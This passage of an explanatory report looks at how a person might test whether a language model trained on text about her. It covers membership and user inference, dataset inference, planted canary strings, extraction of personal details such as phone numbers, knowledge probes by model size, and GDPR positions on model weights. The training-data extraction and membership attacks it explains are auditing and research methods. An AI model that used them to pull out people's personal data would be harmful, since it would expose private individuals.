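Posts by one person aren't independent, though. Orla writes about the same hammers and felts year after year, and she ends every post with the same sign-off. If a model happens to find her style easy to predict, its loss will be low on all her posts, whether or not it trained on them, and averaging can't remove an error that every post shares. If the scores of any two posts have a correlation of ρ, then n posts are worth only

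n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 400 posts are worth 19, and no number of posts can be worth more than 20. The AUC for 400 posts would be 0.62 instead of 0.92.

Comparing her published posts with ones she never published would help, because her habits affect both groups equally. But few people keep hundreds of unpublished posts.

### User inference

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested for a person's writing without needing the exact texts that the developer used. Other samples by the same person will do, because a model that has trained on many of Orla's posts should also predict her new ones better. For m samples, the score is the average log-likelihood ratio

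T = (1/m) · Σ [log p(xᵢ) − log p_ref(xᵢ)]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the tested model gives the person's i-th text and p_ref(xᵢ) is the reference model's probability for it. If the differences for three of Orla's posts are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.7, T is 0.5. The tester flags her if T exceeds a threshold.

The researchers fine-tuned small GPT-Neo models, which means they trained them further on a smaller dataset, and used the original models as references. They left some users out of the fine-tuning and, for the others, kept back a tenth of the texts for the test. The AUC was 0.88 for emails from the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news articles and 0.56 for Reddit comments. The "users" in the news data were websites, so only the other two results concern individual people. Even for the Enron emails, the test identified only 4.4% of the senders at a false-positive rate of 1%, and that figure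 is rough because there were only 136 senders in total.

The news results also show that adding texts from the same source can help very little. The AUC was 0.62 with one article per website and 0.68 with 50. Fifty independent articles should have raised it to about 0.98. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, 50 articles from one site were worth between two and three independent ones.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on pretraining data. Kandpal and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average score, assuming that both models have learned their data perfectly:

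average T ≤ α · χ²

Here α is the person's share of the fine-tuning data, and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. The average Enron sender supplied roughly 1% of the emails. If Orla's posts come to 500,000 tokens in a pretraining set of 10 trillion, her share is one part in 20 million. Her writing would have to be extremely unusual to make up for such a small share.

A person who repeats a phrase across their texts can be easier to detect. When Kandpal and colleagues added the same ten tokens to every comment by some of the Reddit users, the AUC for those users was 0.65 instead of 0.56. Orla's sign-off might therefore help a tester more than the advice above it. But in the news data, cutting such users' contributions from 100 documents each to five lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost 0.5.

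### Dataset inference

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues developed a test for whether a whole collection of texts was in a model's pretraining data. It requires a suspect set, such as Orla's published posts, and a comparison set of similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as posts she never sent. The tester splits both sets in half. For each text in the first halves, the tester computes 52 membership scores, then fits a formula that weights the scores by how well they separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and runs a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

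The researchers tried this on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile, using its held-out texts for comparison. With 1,000 texts, the test detected the training data in every part, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts. It gave no false alarms when they compared two sets of held-out texts. However, they counted any result below p = 0.1 as a detection, which is a lenient threshold for an accusation because it allows a false alarm in up to one case in ten.

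Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to measure how the AUC changes with the amount of text. These are their results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Amount of text | Scientific papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One passage of up to 2,048 tokens | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
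| One document | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Pooling only works if single passages carry some signal. When the AUC for single passages was 0.51, collections reached only 0.50 to 0.65, but when it was 0.53, they reached 0.6 to 0.9. With 500 documents, the AUC was still only 0.50 for computer code and 0.55 for court opinions. Documents in the Pile average about 14,000 tokens, so 500 of them contain far more text than 500 forum posts.

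The figures for large collections are also less certain than they look. Some parts of the Pile have too few held-out documents to fill many separate collections, so Puerto and colleagues drew overlapping ones. If the held-out documents happen to be slightly harder to predict than the training documents, that chance difference will affect nearly every large collection. This may be why the Hacker News result varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.34).

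Further training on a small dataset again made detection easier. After a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained further on Wikipedia articles, 100 documents were enough for an AUC above 0.9. For the same model's pretraining data, 500 documents had given an AUC of about 0.65. In another model, fine-tuned to answer questions, collections of 20 questions gave an AUC of 0.99. But when half of the questions in a collection came from outside the training data, the test was right only half the time. If a filter kept only some of Orla's posts in the training data, the test could therefore miss them.

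### Newer results

The controlled experiment on OLMo 2 showed that pooling can work with far fewer texts when the comparison is nearly ideal. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs, each with one document from the training data and one from outside it, would give an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-positive rate. They would need 13 pairs with their almost perfect reference model, 14 with a model trained on the same data in another order, and 87 with the published model from before that stage of training.

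For Orla, 87 pairs would mean 87 published posts, each matched with an unpublished text of similar length and difficulty. At a false-positive rate of 1%, she would need about one and a half times as many pairs. She would also need an earlier version of the same model, which developers of closed models don't release.

The main practical problem is finding suitable comparison texts. A rejected draft is often rougher than the published version, and a model may predict it less accurately for that reason alone. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes using a language model to write the comparison texts in the person's style. These generated texts may also differ from the real ones, so the method checks whether membership scores separate the two sets better than the wording alone does.

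Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the original method, the synthetic version and a third approach on 25 models. Their main question was whether models had trained on published sets of test questions, which are closer in size to one person's writing than to a web crawl. Only 201 of 335 checks gave the right answer.

When the training texts and held-out texts came from the same source, the original method was right in 28 of 32 checks. It gave false positives when the two sets differed in kind. The synthetic version was right in only 12 of the 32. For Hacker News posts, it flagged the held-out posts and missed the training posts for all four model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute the poor results to training the generator on only 2,000 texts. A tester would probably have even fewer of Orla's posts.

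### Pages by other people

User inference and dataset inference work best on a person's own writing, because one author can supply many similar texts and perhaps some unpublished ones. Pages about a person are harder to combine. Orla might appear in a newspaper profile, a trade directory and a concert program, all by different authors. Each page needs its own comparison texts, and averaging three results improves the separation by a factor of only √3, about 1.7. She may not know that some of the pages exist.

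Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether information about a person was in the training data using only the model's text answers, without needing the pages themselves. The tester gives the model a name and a list of related names and terms, varies the list or the settings, and measures how similar the answers are. The idea is that a model will give consistent descriptions of a person it has learned about and make up varying answers about someone it hasn't.

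On a 7-billion-parameter model with known training data, this method separated people with Wikipedia pages from invented people with an AUC of up to 0.97. One version correctly identified 72.5% of the real people at a false-positive rate of 1%. For Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model whose training data isn't public, the best AUC was 0.94.

However, the comparison favors the test, because each real person's clues came from one Wikipedia page and so belonged together, while each invented person's came from 20 or so unrelated pages. A model could write consistent answers from 20 connected clues without knowing the name, and Qwen's answers sometimes included a remark that an invented person's list looked random. A fairer control would pair an invented name with a real person's clues.

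Consistency is also weak evidence in a case like Orla's, as the stock piano-technician biographies in the earlier worked probe showed.

### Why a membership test isn't proof

Suppose that Orla wants to convince a court or a regulator, and that her test flags the newspaper profile. The developer will want to know how often the test would flag it wrongly. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue that nobody outside the company can answer this. The false-positive rate that matters is

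FPR = Pr[the test flags the profile | the model trained without the profile]

Estimating it would require retraining the same model repeatedly without that one page, but an outsider lacks the rest of the training data, the exact procedure and usually the money.

Testers usually measure instead how often the test flags other pages. Even if those pages match Orla's profile perfectly in date and style, the result may not apply to the profile. Suppose half of all models trained without the profile would still give it a low loss by chance, and this never happens with the other pages. The tester would measure a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the profile is 50%.

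Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts can also mislead, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages but not on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne". Comparing the published text with the Osborne draft would then wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the novels.

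The same could happen if a blogger quoted Orla's profile and the developer collected the blog but not the newspaper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often flag unseen texts that closely resemble real members. They concluded that such tests can identify a group of similar texts that a model has memorized but can't reliably pick out the ones it trained on. This seriously weakens a claim that the newspaper's own page was in the data. It matters less if Orla only wants to show that the data included some text about her, since the blog would count.

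Puerto and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about fine-tuned models and suggest that results like their own AUC of 0.99 could be strong evidence in court. But they measured that AUC on a model whose training data they knew, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate for a company's model. This objection is weaker for fully open models such as OLMo 2, because outsiders can repeat part of the training, as Banaei and colleagues did.

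### Marks planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept a test that the author prepares before publishing. Orla writes a list of 1,000 meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of her web page, where crawlers can read it but visitors won't see it. She keeps the other 999 private. Once a new model comes out, a tester computes its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the tester has decided beforehand to count any rank from 1 to k as a detection, then

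FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of strings. With k = 10 and N = 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. If Orla's string ranks 7th, the test flags her page.

This limit holds without retraining the model. Any model ranks ten of the 1,000 strings lowest, perhaps because they contain common letter pairs. If the model never trained on Orla's string, her random choice is independent of that ranking, so the chance that she picked one of those ten is 10 in 1,000. The argument fails if she chose a string she liked, published any of the others, or used a meaningful phrase that other people might repeat.

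However, a low false-positive rate doesn't make the test sensitive. If one appearance lowers the loss on the string by only 0.1 standard deviations, the string will land in the top 1% about 1.3% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Orla could bring the detection rate close to the 37% in the first table by putting a separately chosen string in each of 400 pages and averaging the ranks. Because she chose each string separately, the ranks would be independent for a model that trained on none of them, however similar the pages are. But a developer's filters may strip hidden text, and she can't use marks to test for the newspaper's old profile or pages that other people control.

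Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which spread a mark through the wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the author uses software that slightly favors words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which a tester can measure. Zhang and colleagues note that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One person could supply that much of a small fine-tuning dataset, but only a far smaller share of a pretraining set.

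### Reproduced text and personal details

A model that reproduces a long passage of Orla's profile word for word provides much stronger evidence than a low loss does. Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the chance that this would happen without training on the passage:

FPR ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Suppose the tester tries 1,000 prompts and the model produces the next 50 tokens of the profile exactly. If each token had only two plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, about a million billion, and the chance of a false positive across all 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. This estimate treats all continuations as equally likely, which they never are, but even a large error would leave the chance tiny. The test only works if the passage is long and hard to predict and the prompt doesn't contain it. A match doesn't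 show whether the model learned the text from the newspaper or from a copy.

Carlini and colleagues' study of GPT-2, which recovered names and contact details, followed these rules, as did a 2023 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues that extended extraction to commercial models. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither study reported any false positives.

Short personal details need more care than long passages because a model can guess them more easily. An email address made from Orla's name and a common provider has perhaps a few dozen plausible forms, so a model that generates several may well guess the right one, as the models in Luo and colleagues' study apparently often did.

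A phone number is harder to guess. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, so if every value were equally likely, a test of 100 attempts would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing Orla's number. But the tester has to check for her number specifically, because in a country where a large share of possible numbers are in use, a model that invents digits will often produce somebody's number.

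## How model size and repetition change the answer

A model with a billion parameters may be unable to give any correct facts about a person whom a much larger model describes correctly, even if both trained on the same pages. How often those pages repeat a fact also matters. A tester therefore needs some idea of which people a model of that size can usually describe in order to interpret its answer about Orla Venstrup.

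### Limited storage and rare names

A model's weights can store only a limited number of facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of between 2 and 3.6 bits of stored information per parameter. A date of birth in the past 80 years is one of about 29,000 possible dates, which takes about 15 bits to record. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold ten such facts about each of 13 million people if it stored nothing else, but the same weights also hold grammar, arithmetic, programming and the rest of what the model learned. Wei and colleagues put the training data of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B at about 9 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store less than a thousandth of a bit for each token.

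Which facts a model stores depends largely on how often they appear in its training data, and some people are mentioned far more often than others. Zipf's law, a rough rule for such patterns, predicts that the name ranked r appears about 1/r as often as the most common one. If the top name appears 10 million times, the thousandth appears 10,000 times and the millionth appears ten times. A model that learns only people with at least 10,000 mentions would know 1,000 of them, and one that needs only 1,000 mentions would know 10,000.

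To recognize names that are a tenth as common, a model must therefore store ten times as many people. If storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, it must be about ten times as large. Each further tenfold drop in frequency would then require another tenfold increase in size, and a piano tuner with one newspaper profile is many times less common in the training text than a well-known person.

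### A test of 1,400 facts

Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, divided into seven tiers of 200 from well known to very obscure. Some 345 of the questions give the name of a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. They also tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. The other questions are mostly about general knowledge and facts from Wikidata, such as the year a university was founded.

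As in the NameRank study, Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer about a researcher against a fact sheet. A correct subfield earned half a point on its own and one point with a matching detail. Wrong answers and "I don't know" earned nothing.

For the 93 open-weight models that Li used to measure the effect of size, the best-fitting line is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N

where A is the share of points earned and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The formula predicts 24% for a model with a billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

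The 16 points partly reflect how Li built the test. Li gave the questions to six models of increasing size and placed each question in the tier of the smallest model that got it right. A half-billion-parameter model defined the first tier and a trillion-parameter model the fifth. From the sorting alone, those two models should score about one seventh and five sevenths, a rise of 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The line's fit to the other 88 models is more informative, because they had no part in the sorting.

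Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Among 41 such models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number of active parameters explained 41%, so a tester should go by total size. For example, Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. It scored 56.4%, close to the 56.8% of Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, and far above the 31.8% of Llama 3.2 3B.

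Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. A recent small model may therefore reason much better than an older one of the same size without recognizing any more people.

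### How far down the list models reach

The questions about researchers all fall in tiers 3 to 7. The scores below cover every question in a tier, so they are only a rough guide to how well models know researchers. They are most useful for tiers 5 and 7, where half of the questions are about researchers.

| Tier | Smallest sorting model that answers | Researcher questions | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), thinking on | GPT-5.5 |
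|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 35 | 13% | 51% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 51 | 5% | 26% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 100 | 0% | 3% | 30% | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 46% | 67% |
| 7 | None | 100 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 18% | 20% |

The median researcher had 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. Grouping researchers by citations is fairer than grouping them by tier, because the tiers already depend on which models recognized them. On average, the 140 models recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 38% of those with 1,000 to 4,999, and 59% of those with at least 10,000. No one in the lowest group was recognized by more than half of the models. According to Li, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably answer these questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Orla has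 less online under her own name than such a researcher, who probably has several papers and a university page.

Even the 18% and 20% in tier 7 probably overstate what the largest models know. SmolLM2 360M, with only 360 million parameters, also scored 18% there. It almost never declined to answer, and the scoring did not penalize wrong answers. Of the 345 researchers, 62 work in computer security, so a model that answered "computer security" for everyone would earn half a point on 18% of the questions.

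Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the tier 7 questions. But when tested on In the Weights, the same model invented a film career for one commenter. Li's researcher questions invite the model to say it doesn't know, which may explain much of the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that every small model invents facts about people, or that a model that does so in one test will do so in another.

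### Namesakes and a scoring floor

Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced an earlier version of the study with Li's code and published a critique on LessWrong. They found that 86 of the 345 researcher questions were ambiguous, because the name belonged to at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each. A model could describe one of them correctly and get no credit. Between 22% and 31% of the questions in each tier were ambiguous.

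Some of the expected answers were also doubtful. Li's answer sheet gave Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases. Li's paper lists Suciu as a highly cited researcher whom few models recognize (18%), but some of those failures may be due to errors in the answer sheet.

The critique's most serious finding was that Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. Tier scores could be negative because the earlier version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. A small model that answered 6 of a tier's 200 questions correctly, got 150 wrong and declined the other 44 would score (6 − 150)/200, or −0.72. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, the floor at zero raised the overall score from about −0.39 to about 0.05. For models with more than 500 billion parameters, it raised the score only from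 0.51 to 0.57.

In the revised paper, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions, including 59 about researchers who share a name with another well-cited author. Li's rule for flagging namesakes was stricter than the critique's, so some ambiguous questions may remain. Removing the 89 questions changed the size estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so the scoring rule mattered far more than the namesakes did. However, the new scoring rule rewards guessing, as SmolLM2's score shows.

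### Why size estimates for closed models are unreliable

Li also uses the formula in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A score 5 percentage points higher would double that estimate. Li's 90% range runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and the original paper had estimated 9.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after removing the floor and the ambiguous questions, but they regard such different results as evidence of problems with the method and don't claim that theirs is the true size.

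Models of known size show the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The formula gives 2.2 trillion when the model thinks before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't, although the weights are the same.

The general relationship between model size and scores is much more secure. Benjamin and Lawrence found that size explained between 78% and 92% of the variation in scores, depending on the scoring choices. They also confirmed that newer open models of the same size hadn't improved on these questions. A tester can therefore expect a larger model to know more people, but shouldn't use an estimated size to decide whether a particular closed model ought to know Orla. It is more reliable to test that model on people who have been written about roughly as much as Orla.

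### Why Claude Opus scores fell

Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on the whole test, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the fall mainly to refusals. The tier 5 results support this, with Opus 4.1 included for comparison:

| Model | Points earned in tier 5 | Wrong answers | Remainder, mostly refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 59% | 5% | 36% |
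| Opus 4.8 | 41% | 4% | 55% |
| Opus 4.1, thinking off | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| Opus 4.1, thinking on | 71% | 6% | 23% |

The newer versions made slightly fewer mistakes than Opus 4.6 and declined to answer much more often. This fits users' reports that Opus 4.8 refused more of their authorship tests. Turning on thinking nearly tripled Opus 4.1's score in tier 5, so its weights held many facts that it didn't state without thinking.

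But a model may also decline more often because it knows less. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both got the same 15 rare questions wrong, and they never gave the same wrong answer. Versions that share weights typically give the same wrong answer at least 30% of the time, so Anthropic may have trained these two separately. If so, Opus 4.7 could have learned fewer of the facts. Li acknowledges that the refusals make retained knowledge plausible but don't prove it.

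If Opus 4.6 recognizes Orla and Opus 4.8 doesn't, that is weak evidence that Anthropic removed her from the training data, because a tester could see the same result if she were still in it.

### Copies, size and total data

Li's study can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the number of times each name appeared in the training data is unknown for most of the models. The *Hubble* models can, because Wei and colleagues controlled how often each invented biography appeared. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same biographies and about 500 billion tokens of web text. The loss test gave these AUCs:

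| Copies of a biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed about four times as many copies to give a similar result. An 8-billion-parameter model that never saw the biographies scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the texts alone didn't reveal which group they belonged to.

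The total amount of training data also matters. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens, with the same number of copies, and it memorized more on nearly every task. If memorization depends on a text's share of the training data, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens correspond to 320 copies in 10 trillion, about the amount companies use to train their leading models. Those models are also far larger than the *Hubble* models, which should partly offset the dilution. The experiment can't show how the two effects balance at that scale.

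The order of the training data also affects memorization. The models forgot texts that appeared only early in training, and they memorized more than usual when all the copies came in the last quarter. An outsider almost never knows at what point in training a developer used a given page.

Exact copies and varied pages help different tests. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on biographies that stated the same facts in different words. It recovered details from a name alone more often than the model trained on many exact copies. When the prompt contained everything except the missing detail, it chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. A similar model with a billion parameters couldn't write out the details at all. Three different articles about Orla might therefore make her easier for a large model to recognize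 than three copies of one profile, while the three copies would make that profile easier to detect with a membership test.

The particular fact also has to be repeated in the training data. On Li's questions about places and institutions, models answered correctly about the names of obscure ones 30% of the time and about their founding or opening years 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the rates were 73% and 47%. Nearly every article about a famous bridge gives its name, but few mention the year it opened. Similarly, most pages about Orla would say that she tunes pianos, and perhaps only one that she built boats. In *Hubble*, details near the end of a biography were also generally harder to recover from a short prompt.

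### Reading an answer by model size

Testers can check a result by comparing two sizes from the same model family. If only the larger model gives a correct, specific detail about Orla, that is the usual pattern for real knowledge. If only the smaller one gets it right, the cause may be a lucky guess, a namesake or a refusal by the larger model. Li discarded questions with this reversed pattern when sorting them into tiers, because they were often ambiguous.

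The tier scores also give a rough idea of what a blank means. The table applies the earlier formula for a blank to Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.5. It assumes an even chance that the training data included pages about a person, and uses a tier score as r, the chance that the model would produce a correct detail if it did. For someone as hard to recognize as a tier 5 researcher, r is 0%, 30% and 95% for the three models. For someone in tier 7, it is at most 0%, 6% and 20%, and Orla is probably harder still. These figures are illustrations, because the scores include questions that aren't about people, and a blank from a model that refuses more often would leave a higher chance that its training data included pages about the person.

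| Model | Positive: a correct detail that control names don't produce | Negative: no such detail |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion parameters | Unusual for a private person, so the tester should check for a lucky guess or a namesake first. If the detail holds up, the data probably repeated it many times. | Almost no evidence. The chance stays at 50% in both tiers. |
| Mid-sized, about 70 billion | Good evidence of training on text about the person, probably several pages or many copies. | Weak evidence. The chance falls to 41% for tier 5 and 48% for tier 7. |
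| Frontier, among the most capable of its time | Good evidence even for a little-known person, but the model is also better at guessing from clues, so the controls must match closely. | Strong evidence for tier 5, where the chance falls to about 5%. For tier 7, it falls only to 44%. |

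## What data-protection law makes of a test result

If a model describes Orla Venstrup correctly, she may want the developer to tell her what data it holds about her, and to correct or delete that data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her such rights over her personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A developer's copy of her newspaper profile is personal data, and so is a chatbot's sentence about her. Regulators disagree about whether the model's weights can be personal data too. If they can, she can make demands about the model itself as well as its training data and outputs.

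### Are the weights personal data?

Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, thinks language models don't store personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) points out that a model splits a name like Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and stores only how these tokens relate to one another. The EU's highest court has treated vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those is meant to identify one car. The link between "Mü" and "ller", in the authority's view, reflects patterns in German rather than facts about a particular Mia Müller.

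The Hamburg data protection authority also doubts that extraction attacks change this. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Attacks on models require expertise, and checking the results requires the original training data. One study put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority objects that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

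Hamburg is right that the weights contain no file on Mia Müller, but its argument about fragments fits poorly with the planted biographies in *Hubble*. After training on enough copies of a biography, those models could sometimes supply the invented person's details from the name alone, which general patterns of language can't explain. The argument about effort is also weak for recognition probes, because they are ordinary questions and Orla can check an answer about her old job building boats without searching nine terabytes of text.

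The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common positions, took a different view five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of getting personal data about people in the training set out of it, either directly from the weights or through queries, is "insignificant" for any data subject. That assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

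Because the test covers "any data subject", a model that readily gives facts it learned about even one Nobel laureate fails it, so the models behind the leading chatbots can hardly be anonymous. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, reaches a similar conclusion about large language models in general. This means the law applies to the model, but it doesn't show that the weights hold anything about Orla.

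The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could still agree with Hamburg. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, seems closer to the EDPB's view. When it opened a consultation on the subject, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data (BfDI, 2025).

### The tests that regulators name

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to document why. The EDPB lists kinds of attack that the developer might have tested:

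- membership inference, and attribute inference, which works out a person's traits;
- exfiltration, which gets data out of the model;
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training text;
- model inversion, which works backward from a model's outputs to its inputs;
- reconstruction, which rebuilds training records.

The EDPB sets no pass mark, and it warns that resisting these attacks is no evidence of resistance to others.

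Hamburg's data protection authority considers membership inference irrelevant to whether a model stores personal data, because it estimates only whether a developer used certain data. The EDPB, by contrast, gives it as an example of what someone could realistically infer from a model, although its footnotes cite a paper in which Zhang and colleagues argue that such tests can't prove a model was trained on particular data. When a test correctly detects a text because of its effect on the loss, the text has left some trace in the weights, but that trace may be far too faint to reveal a fact about anyone.

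A poor score on a membership test is also weak evidence of anonymity. Suppose a developer reports an average AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The test would produce the same average if it did no better than chance for 96% of the people in the data and detected the other 4% perfectly, perhaps because many sites had copied pages about them. The EDPB's standard protects those 4% too, so a developer should report results for the most exposed people as well as the average.

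The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives more detail on when and how to test. Bouguettaya, in *France*, dates the original guidance to July 22, 2025. The CNIL lists warning signs, including names and exact birth dates in the data, rare or duplicated records, and many parameters relative to the amount of data. A language model trained on unmodified web text shows enough of these signs that the CNIL considers testing necessary. A few quick prompts may be enough to show that a model has memorized text, but failing to find any memorized text this way doesn't prove that there is none.

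The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on medical reports with the direct identifiers removed. Simple questions get the model to reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports would leak just as easily, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

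A model considered anonymous may also lose that status when attacks improve. The developer may then have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with other French bodies to build shared software for these tests, which should make them cheaper.

### When membership alone is sensitive

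Learning that a page was in a general model's training data usually reveals little about the person, since the tester already has the page. It can reveal much more if the developer drew the data from a narrow group. The CNIL gives the example of a model that recognizes household appliances from electricity use. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which could reveal that their data was used for training.

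A more serious case would be a model fine-tuned by a company on posts from a forum for people with epilepsy. A tester with samples of Orla's writing about pianos could try user inference, which doesn't need the posts themselves. If the test correctly flagged Orla as a contributor to the training data, that would suggest she has epilepsy or is close to someone who does, although nothing the tester holds mentions epilepsy. The GDPR gives health data special protection.

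The flag would often be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues' test did little better than guessing on Reddit comments, and writing about a different subject would probably be even harder to match. A wrong flag could do as much damage as a correct one, because Orla would have trouble disproving it.

Membership in the training data could also be sensitive for a single post from a members-only forum. A positive test would suggest that someone had copied the post outside the forum, even if the test revealed nothing new about the post's author.

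### What Orla can ask for

Suppose a model mentions the cinema's player piano in two of ten answers about Orla, as in the earlier worked probe, and in none about the control names. Orla can use this result in a request to the developer.

Under the right of access, Orla can ask for a copy of the training data about her and for any available information about its source. The developer may reply that it can't find her in the data, since the GDPR doesn't require it to keep data identifiable just to answer such requests. But it must let her supply details that would help it search, such as her username or the address of the newspaper profile. The CNIL suggests that developers index the addresses of the pages they collect. Looking up the profile's address in such an index would answer Orla's question far better than any membership test could, although the GDPR doesn't require developers to keep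 every address.

For the model itself, the CNIL suggests that a developer ask the person for the prompts that seem to reveal her data, and then try prompts of its own. If the developer confirms that the model has memorized something about her, it must tell her and, if she asks for a copy, give examples of the output. If it can't tell whether the model has memorized anything about her but still has the training data, the CNIL recommends that it confirm to her that it used her data and that the model may have retained it.

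The CNIL also warns that a model's correct answer may come from general correlations or from a web search added by the product. Orla should therefore send the results for the control names along with her own and state that search was off.

Her rights to correction and erasure have limits. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer, which is very high if it has to retrain the model. A false report that someone committed a crime or died weighs heavily, but a developer could probably refuse to retrain a model over a true statement about a player piano.

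How much Orla can ask for also depends on which of the four claims her evidence supports:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Request it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A text naming her was in the training data | A specific detail that the control names don't produce | A copy of the text and its source, with the profile's address to help the search |
| (b) Her own writing was in the training data | The model names "feltandwire" as the author of an unpublished post | The same, with her username |
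| (c) The weights hold facts tied to her name | The same specific detail, with web search and memory off | A check of the model, then correction or erasure |
| (d) The product states facts about her | A saved answer | Correction or erasure of the output |

The player-piano answers are good evidence for (c) and (d) and indirect evidence for (a). They are not evidence for (b), because the detail could have come entirely from the newspaper.

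Hamburg's position would rule out requests about the model itself but not those in the last row. Its paper gives the example of a person who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets a wrong answer. That person can still ask the company to correct the output. The dispute over the weights therefore matters most for open-weight models, because they can run without the original developer's filters.

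### A wrong birthday

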